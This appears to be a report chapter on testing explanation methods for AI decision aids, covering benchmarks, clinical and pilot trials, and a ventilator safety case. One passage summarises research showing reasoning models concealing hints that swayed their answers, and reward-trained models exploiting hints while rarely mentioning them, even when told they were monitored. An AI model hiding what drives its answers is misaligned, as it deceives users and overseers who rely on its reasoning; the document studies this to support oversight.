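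The 2026 benchmark from Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti tests explanation methods on trained models, using artificial data. Its pictures are silhouettes of birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The experimenters measure how much the wings matter by removing them and recording the change in the model's output. Deleting part of a picture usually produces one unlike those the model was trained on, but here the training data already include birds with missing parts. The experimenters also turned the birds' outlines into time series, and built a table of numbers from a known formula with three inputs.

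They compared nine explanation methods with these measured effects. The scores below are averages, and 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Table of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
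| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, window version | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, region version | not tested | 0.39 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. KernelSHAP scored very low on time series, probably because the experimenters treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate input.

A benchmark with known answers tests explanations only against its designers' definition of importance, so the gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. For the table of numbers, the experimenters defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input falls by one small step out of 100, which is almost what a gradient measures. SHAP compares the input with a baseline instead, so it can score badly here even when it correctly measures importance relative to that baseline.

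Artificial data also lack much of what makes real cases hard, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge. A method that does well on bird silhouettes may still fail on a wet taxiway at dusk.

### Heat maps and radiologists

Medical researchers often treat experts' judgement as the known answer. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays for ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid in the lungs. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the heat maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating signs of disease.

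This is good evidence that the maps were poor guides to where a doctor should look, but weaker evidence that they were unfaithful, since a faithful map of a network that relies on chest drains would also miss the lesion. In Co-12 terms, comparing maps with an expert's judgment measures coherence.

*PulmoX-Net* (2026), a more recent study, found much better agreement. It describes a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, with heat maps from Grad-CAM. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps and judged that 95 at least partly matched the expected abnormality. On average, they rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5. But all 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and doctors least need a warning in those cases.

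The clinicians also noticed that nine of the maps highlighted irrelevant artefacts. These nine may be the most useful result for an assessor, because engineers could cover the artefact in each X-ray and check whether the network still gives the right answer. If the network's confidence collapses, the map has helped find a fault in the network, but if nothing changes, the map was probably wrong.

### Stability and agreement between methods

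To test stability, an engineer changes an input slightly, for example by raising the crosswind by one knot, and compares the explanations before and after. Common measures are the correlation between the two rankings of inputs and the overlap between the inputs ranked highest in each. The engineer first has to confirm that the network's output has barely changed, because the explanation may rightly change if the output does.

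A heat map that highlights the left lung in every X-ray would pass this stability test perfectly because it never changes, but it would be worthless as an explanation. Instability is also not always a fault in the explanation. If a network treats crosswinds above 25 knots quite differently from those below, the basis for its score can change abruptly at 25 knots even when the score does not, and a faithful explanation would change too.

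Agreement tests apply several explanation methods to the same output. Nauta and colleagues classify agreement as coherence because the methods can share an error. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all work backwards through the network from its output. On the bird silhouettes, their scores were within 0.002 of one another, and all three were far from the true importances. Agreement among these three would be weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a method that only reruns the network.

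Disagreement between two explanation methods is also hard to interpret, since they may measure different things. It is most useful as a reason to run a deletion test on the inputs they disagree about. *EXCODER* (2026), on explanations for time series, similarly combines deletion, stability and agreement tests, each covering a different Co-12 property.

### Models that explain themselves in words

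Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. An assessor might hope to read the model's reasons there. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with a method that Young (2026) describes and repeats in *Lie to Me*:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.
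3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the proportion of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In other experiments, they rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

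Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had almost no relation to model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had previously given the hinted answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

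DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement as causes. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. On the same cases, the overall figure was 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6 per cent with a combination of keyword rules and three other language models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. A company that reports a single faithfulness rate should therefore also report the hints, the model's version and how the judge decided.

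Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that users would see. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, against 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a diversion assistant behaved like this, an accident investigator with the full log might discover what had influenced it, but the pilot would have seen no sign of it. The display therefore needs to be tested separately from the log.

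*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines how 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, adapt their answers to a user's views. The models received the same information about the user either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email lookup. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

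An explanation counted as faithful only if the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the information was not enough. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message.

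Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the preference without the reasoning recording it:

unrecorded influence = proportion of answers that follow the preference × (1 − proportion of those whose reasoning records it).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60 per cent of those, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of all answers follow the preference without disclosing it. This figure is more useful to an assessor than the faithfulness rate alone, because a model that rarely follows such a hint will produce few undisclosed cases even if its faithfulness rate is low.

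The experiment used opinions on topics such as politics and ethics, so its figures may not apply to aviation. But a cockpit assistant would receive forecasts and airline notes mostly through data links, which resemble the tool more than the user's message. If testers typed every hint into the pilot's question, the assistant could look more faithful than it would be in flight.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, by looking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a tester might ask whether airport A is nearer than B, and then whether B is nearer than A. If the model says yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument did not come from a consistent comparison of distances. Models trained to reason at length did better but still sometimes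 failed.

Other researchers edit the reasoning itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. When that happens, the answer may not have depended on the written steps.

These tests all compare one piece of output with another. Parcalabescu and Frank, whom the same paper cites, argue that such tests measure consistency rather than the model's internal workings. An explanation that correctly mentions a planted hint could still be wrong about every other reason it lists. The tests are therefore better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

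### From 3,000 explanations to a claim about the system

So far, the deletion tests and planted hints have judged individual explanations. A certifier wants to know about explanations the system has yet to give. Suppose an applicant draws 3,000 independent flights at random from the diversion assistant's operational design domain, tests the explanation for each, and finds none that is unfaithful. Setting the chance of this result, (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, equal to 5 per cent gives

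p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent, or one explanation in 1,000. When no failures are observed, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. One failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16 per cent, and three failures to about 0.26 per cent.

An applicant could use such a bound to support a claim that the assistant can explain its rankings faithfully on at least 99.9 per cent of flights in the domain. EASA has no agreed way to show that explanations are valid under EXP-17, but an assessor could at least check this claim. The claim would apply only to the kind of flights sampled and the test used.

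The samples have to be independent. Moments from the same flight share weather and airports, so 3,000 moments from ten flights would provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate flights. Gema and colleagues faced a similar problem because their models answered many variations of each scenario. To account for this, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios.

The bound also depends on how many unfaithful explanations the test catches. If it detects only a proportion s of them, a clean result limits s × p, and the bound on p becomes 0.1 per cent divided by s. A test that catches half of them supports a bound of 0.2 per cent. To estimate s, the applicant could mix in known false explanations, such as the swapped explanations of two flights, and measure the proportion that the test rejects. Swapped explanations are probably easier to catch than subtle errors, so this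 would probably overestimate s. The 30 per cent error that a decision tree revealed in the best metric suggests that nobody should assume s is close to 1.

An overall bound can hide a weakness in rare conditions. If 1 per cent of the sampled flights had smoke in the cabin, only 30 of the 3,000 tested this. With no failures among them, the upper bound for flights with smoke is about 9.5 per cent. An applicant that wants a bound of 0.1 per cent for emergencies needs 3,000 emergencies. In practice these have to be simulated, so the applicant must also argue that the simulator is realistic.

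The bound may not hold after an update, because an explanation method that worked for the old weights may be inaccurate for the new ones. After retraining the network or changing the explanation tool, the applicant needs a new sample. It should not include flights that engineers examined while fixing earlier failures, since the repaired system may do well only on those flights.

Nor does the bound cover flights outside the operational design domain, because the sample contains none. Suppose 2 per cent of flights in service fall outside it, perhaps because of volcanic ash, and 30 per cent of the explanations on those flights are unfaithful. Even if the rate inside the domain is only 0.1 per cent, the overall rate is

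0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.007,

or seven times the bound that the applicant reported. If the assistant can recognise such flights, it can withhold its explanation and tell the pilot why. The applicant would then have to test the detector too, because every flight it misses still produces an explanation that looks like all the others.

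## Experiments with people who use explanations

Even if 99.9 per cent of the diversion assistant's explanations are faithful, pilots may ignore them, misread them or follow a bad ranking because of them. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure.

### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations often mix four outcomes. Understanding is how well people know why the system behaves as it does. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Performance is the quality of the decisions the person and the system reach together.

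These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A pilot who learns that the assistant ignores air traffic understands it better and may trust it less. Different regulatory aims also need different outcomes:

| Outcome | Usual measure | Regulatory aims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting what the system will do | EASA's aim that users can anticipate the system; the AI Act's requirement that deployers can interpret its output |
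| Trust | Questionnaires | EASA's expectation that explanations build trust, where the system deserves it |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice | The FDA's criterion that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation; the AI Act's concern with automation bias |
| Performance | Accuracy and time | Any claim that the person and the system are safe together |

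A common way to score appropriate reliance comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants decide alone, see the advice, then decide again. This gives two rates:

relative AI reliance = people who switch to right advice ÷ people who were wrong at first and received right advice

relative self-reliance = people who keep their right answer ÷ people who were right at first and received wrong advice

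Suppose 20 pilots first choose a poor airport and the assistant recommends a good one. If 15 switch, relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. Another 10 first choose a good airport and the assistant recommends a poor one. If only 4 keep their choice, relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. Ideally both would be 100 per cent. Counting only how often pilots agreed with the assistant would not show that six of them abandoned a good choice.

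### Clear models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

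In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see this amount corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

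Information overload seems to be the main cause. Adding a note that an apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the disadvantage of the clear model. People also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. A cockpit display might therefore help more by flagging an unusual flight than by listing all 16 factors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured the accuracy of human-AI teams on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

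### Doctors shown a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues ran an experiment in 2022 and 2023. As The Hospitalist describes it, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

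Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is close to the case that regulators hope explanations will handle, in which a model has a bad reason, the display reveals it, and an expert is looking at it. The result is strong evidence against relying on users to catch a model's faults, although a written case in a survey is less engaging than a real patient.

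### Newer trials with doctors

Nicolson and colleagues measured all four outcomes separately, or nearly so. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, in three stages of 65 images each. They worked alone in the first stage, with a model's estimate in the second, and with explanations that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training in the third.

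Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and the model alone had an error of 9.4 days. Explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates but had no significant effect on trust or reliance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent, but this change was not significant either.

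With only ten participants, the study cannot rule out a useful benefit. The analysis also compared the stages as if each had different participants, which usually makes a real effect harder to detect. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The effect of explanations varied between participants. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent with explanations, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Participants who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience, predicted who these participants would be. An average can therefore hide a group of users who perform worse when shown explanations.

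*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of this field, reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent with heat maps added, and only the first gain was significant. The reviewers judged just 15.7 per cent of the studies they assessed to be at low risk of bias.

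Citations are a more natural explanation for a doctor than a heat map. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

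The two reliance rates came out almost equal, at 64.3 per cent for switching to right advice and 64.6 per cent for resisting wrong advice. They look very different once separated by whether the physician thought at least one source supported the model's answer:

| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
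| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The physicians used the sources sensibly, since the model was right more often when its sources seemed to support it. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. There were few cases of wrong advice, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a problem for the FDA's criterion on independent review, because these physicians had to assess each source, which is more than a busy doctor would normally do.

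It is also unclear whether doctors improve on a language model's diagnoses. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An earlier trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

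The new trials show more clearly than the earlier experiments who benefits and when. They also weaken the objection that explanations fail only because experimenters test the public on unfamiliar tasks. Predictions often help professionals, but in the two imaging studies, heat maps and similar explanations added little on average. Chanda and colleagues show that evidence a professional can read is much more strongly associated with behaviour, both good and bad.

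### Pilots choosing an airport

*Beyond Recommendations* describes the experiment closest to the diversion assistant, with 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first group had a table of airport information and no AI. The second received ranked recommendations, with yellow and red highlights showing which criteria an airport barely met or failed. The third saw similar highlights throughout the flight but got no recommendations. The fourth saw the same highlights as the third and also got recommendations once an emergency began.

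In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover is Hamburg's usual alternate, so it was filling up with other diverted flights. The system did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed.

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. The risk was six times as high, but with such small groups the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. Four of eight pilots did so with highlights alone and three of eight with the combination, and neither group differed significantly from the group without AI.

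All three AI groups had highlights, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of explaining a recommendation, but it shows that highlights alone can mislead. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Pilots knew that the runways were usable, but many found the colour hard to ignore. Pilots without highlights dismissed the same information with a short comment or did not mention it.

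In interviews, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A precise label might have been more useful to these pilots than a Shapley value.

### Air traffic controllers

Researchers have tested systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by advising them which aircraft to turn and by how much. In the European project MAHALO, Westin, Borst and colleagues varied two features of this advice with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analysed the data from 32 of them (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

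The advice varied in conformance, meaning how closely it matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts. It followed that controller's habits, the group's habits or a calculated optimum. The advice also varied in transparency. Controllers saw only a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation that included the system's target distance between the aircraft.

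Conformance affected how far controllers agreed with the advice, but the direction of the effect varied between scenarios. Transparency had no significant main effect, though acceptance tended to fall as transparency increased. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers who could see the intended distance compared it with the margin they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the advised one typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

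The controllers may have rejected the advice because they understood it better, so this result should not be counted as a failure of transparency. The experiment cannot show whether they were right to reject it, because the advice differed in style and margin but contained no planted errors. It measures only acceptance, while a certifier needs evidence of appropriate reliance.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from a newer simulator study, in which controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents manage traffic. The simpler agent, Hawk, follows rules and highlights any aircraft that might come too close to the one it is directing. The other, Falcon, optimises the routes of many aircraft together and displays its complete plans.

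The display helped controllers see that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked a faster aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". Falcon's plans gave controllers more information but were harder to interpret. Controllers also came to distrust an agent that repeatedly acted late, however clearly it showed what it was doing.

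This evidence is qualitative and has no comparison group, so it does not show how often such displays help. It does suggest that this one worked because controllers already think in terms of which aircraft matter to which, and so could check the agent's reasons against their own.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a related proposal for testing AI controllers in a simulated copy of UK airspace, expects human assessments to establish whether the agents' explanations are valid and to match the explanations' level of detail to the assessor's expertise and available time. Experts can judge whether a displayed plan is good, but they would need a technical test to know whether the agent's stated reasons produced it.

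### Time pressure, workload and expertise

The pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* behaved differently when time was short. When an airport was closed but they had plenty of fuel, nearly all of them came up with their own options. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, most of the pilots who were given recommendations considered only the system's first choice.

Recommendations did not clearly save time in that emergency, because pilots had to check them. The group that had also used the system during normal flight decided 82 seconds faster on average than the group that saw only recommendations, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.073). Many pilots in the faster group had already picked an airport in case they needed to land urgently, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. This fits EASA's view that real-time explanations are of little use in time-critical situations and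 suggests giving pilots the information earlier.

Workload has a similar effect even without an emergency. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, asked 34 people to identify objects in blurred pictures while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. When the recordings indicated high workload, the odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload. Heat maps made no significant difference at either level.

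At low workload, people with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. At high workload, they were less accurate than the AI alone. They became much worse at judging when to switch to the AI's answer, though they did not simply obey it. Participants always gave their own answer first, which tends to reduce over-reliance, so a system that shows its advice immediately could do worse.

Busy people may not look at an explanation at all. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 participants controlled simulated drones while an AI raised alerts on one of their tasks. As workload rose, they relied more on the alerts and verified fewer of them, although many were false. How often they used the AI's explanations depended on the priority of the task and not on workload, so they did not use explanations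 more when they were most likely to make mistakes.

Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of X-rays in which explanations helped non-experts but did not significantly help experts. Expertise also gives only partial protection against bad explanations. The controllers watching Hawk used their expertise to spot a bad reason, but Jabbour's clinicians, who were also professionals, failed to act on one. This is possibly because controllers judge closing speeds every day, whereas few clinicians would expect a diagnosis to depend on bone density and know what to do when it does. An applicant should therefore test pilots on the kinds of reason the display will show.

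### Why faithful explanations fail and unfaithful ones persuade

A faithful explanation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the explanation, understands it, recognises that the reason it gives is bad, and has a better option. People in the apartment experiment failed at the first step, because they overlooked the strange apartment even though the decisive weight was in view. The clinicians in Jabbour's study probably failed at a later step.

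Some explanations also leave out the information that would expose the fault. Zhang and colleagues point out that a faithful heat map for a wrong answer often highlights a sensible part of the picture. The highlights for Hanover could have matched the system's criteria exactly and still not included traffic. A pilot would have had to notice that a factor was missing, which is much harder than spotting one that looks wrong.

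An unfaithful explanation only has to give a reason that seems good to persuade the user. The language model does this when it mentions airport A's cardiac hospital, even though the network's choice of A was not based on the hospital. Pilots who check will find that the hospital exists, which may make them more confident in the ranking. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the trust that persuasive explanations of wrong advice can create.

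Most experiments have not separated this effect from faithfulness. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, the sources may not have shaped the model's answer. A direct test needs explanations that the experimenters know to be false. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created such explanations by shuffling the contributions that the display assigned to different factors, and showed them to clinicians for ten cases without saying that anything was wrong. If clinicians respond to shuffled explanations as they do to real ones, the content of the real ones is not influencing them.

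### A trial for the diversion assistant

A sound trial would give two groups of professional crews the same rankings from the same assistant but show the explanations to only one group. Both groups would take the same training course and have the same forecasts, runway data and map, since a benefit might otherwise come from the extra data. Crews of two are better than single pilots because a captain normally discusses a diversion with the first officer.

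Each crew could handle eight scenarios over two sessions, six with a right recommendation and two with a wrong one. The wrong recommendations are essential for measuring over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that could not measure it because it used only correct advice. Researchers also cannot wait for errors to occur naturally, because they may be too rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which only 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions were wrong. Adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 cases, which is just 0.2 per cent of all observations but a tenth of the wrong predictions.

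Two wrong recommendations out of eight is still a far higher rate than crews should meet in service. Crews in the trial may become suspicious, so it would probably underestimate over-reliance. Starting with a few correct recommendations would reduce this problem. *Beyond Recommendations* opened with a scenario in which the system performed well.

Each crew should receive two wrong recommendations. The explanation should reveal the fault in one, for example by showing that the assistant used a forecast six hours old. The other should result from a factor the assistant never considered, so the explanation cannot reveal the fault. Researchers should draw the recommendations from a pool of perhaps a dozen, since results from only two scenarios might be peculiar to them. Half the crews in each group should also have to handle an engine failure and decide within a few minutes.

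Researchers need to decide carefully which recommendations are wrong. The four pilots who helped plan *Beyond Recommendations* said that they would avoid Casablanca in the heart-attack scenario, but 31 of the 32 pilots in the experiment chose it. Before the trial, a larger panel with full information and no time pressure should judge whether each airport is acceptable. The researchers can then drop scenarios on which the panel is divided.

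Schemmer's measure requires crews to choose an airport before they see the ranking. In service they would see the ranking immediately, so a trial in which they choose first could make the display look safer than it is. The main trial should therefore show the ranking immediately and record how often crews accept correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. A smaller group without the ranking would show how often crews avoid the wrong airport on their own.

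The number of crews depends on the difference the applicant wants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the rejection rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. For a change between 60 and 40 per cent, n is about 95. Each crew supplies two such decisions, but a sceptical crew is likely to be sceptical both times. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, the total rises by a factor of 1.3, and each group needs about 62 crews. That is 124 crews in all, far more than the eight pilots per group in *Beyond Recommendations*. Comparing the two kinds of fault, or calm and busy crews, would take more.

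Suppose the trial gave these results:

| | Ranking only | Ranking with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60% | 40% |
| Good decisions in service, if 95% of recommendations are right | 88.5% | 92.25% |

The last row assumes that crews choose badly when they reject a right recommendation and well when they reject a wrong one. On that measure, the explanations improve performance by almost four points. But in 1,000 diversions with 50 wrong recommendations, crews would accept 30 of the wrong ones with explanations, compared with 20 without. Rejecting a good airport may only cost the airline money, while accepting a bad one could mean landing on a runway that is too short. The applicant should therefore set a minimum rejection rate for wrong recommendations before the trial, and a higher average should not make up for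 missing it.

A third group could see fluent, true statements about the recommended airport that are unrelated to how the network ranked it. If these crews accepted wrong recommendations as often as crews with faithful explanations, then faithfulness would not be helping crews reject wrong recommendations, though it might still help engineers. Trust questionnaires and a test of how well crews predict the next ranking would help to interpret the result, but neither should be a criterion for passing the display.

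The trial might also show that explanations help crews reject a recommendation based on an old forecast but not one that ignores traffic. In that case the applicant could claim a benefit only for faults the display can reveal. For the other faults, the applicant would have to add traffic to the assistant or change the diversion procedure so that crews always check with air traffic control.

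## Certification trials, interviews with assessors and audits of approved devices

A deletion test or a crew trial gives an applicant evidence about explanations, but the applicant still has to persuade an assessor that this evidence supports a safety claim. Companies rarely publish these arguments. Most public examples come from researchers, or from regulators who have tested their guidance on experimental systems.

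### Explanations in the safety case for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a neural network that advises when to take an intensive-care patient off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The network uses 25 features, including sedation level and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready within the next hour. The safety requirement is that this prediction be timely.

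Jia and colleagues drew the argument as a tree. The claim at the top, that the network meets the safety requirement, splits into claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and the verification and validation. These split again until a piece of evidence can support each claim directly. Explanation methods provide evidence for three of the lower claims:

| Claim | Explanation method | Evidence |
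|---|---|---|
| The training respects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Some patients whose tubes doctors had to reinsert made one prediction worse |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | Feature importance | The five most important features match clinical practice |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals | The examples found for one patient changed at least five features |

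The choice of algorithm determined whether the case needed post-hoc explanations. Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their convolutional network scored 0.923, while two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored 0.827 and 0.808. A simpler neural network, also opaque, scored 0.784, below both readable models. They would have preferred a readable model if one had performed about as well. Rudin's argument for readable models implies that applicants should make this kind of comparison, and here the convolutional network's extra complexity did improve performance.

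The team had to decide whether to train the network on patients whose breathing tubes doctors reinserted within 48 hours of removing them. Doctors may have removed some of these tubes too early, and the network could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the reinsertion cases correctly predicted that the test patient still needed the ventilator.

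The team then estimated how much each training example z had affected the other network's wrong prediction, using an influence function:

influence(z) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the network's error on one patient, ∇ shows how that error changes with the network's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive value means that counting z more heavily in training would increase the error on the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tubes had been reinserted, and the team left this group out of the training data.

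This is weak support for the decision, because the team already suspected these patients and chose a test case on which the networks disagreed. Counting how often each network wrongly predicted "ready" across all test patients would give more direct evidence. Influence functions are more useful when nobody knows which data to suspect, since experts can use them to narrow thousands of records down to a few dozen.

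The team used DeepLIFT to show that the network relied on valid factors. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. Sedation had the highest average importance score across the dataset, followed by the oxygen supply, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking reasonable, and it largely agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

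In the safety case, this claim depends on two smaller ones: that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, and that clinical evidence supports its ranking. The team supports the first with technical reasons, such as DeepLIFT's ability to handle abrupt changes in the gradient. A faithfulness test on this network would fit under the same claim and strengthen it considerably. The second tests whether the ranking agrees with clinical evidence, so a plausible but wrong ranking would pass. The reference input is also worth checking, because it sets every feature to its lowest value in the data and probably describes a patient who could not exist.

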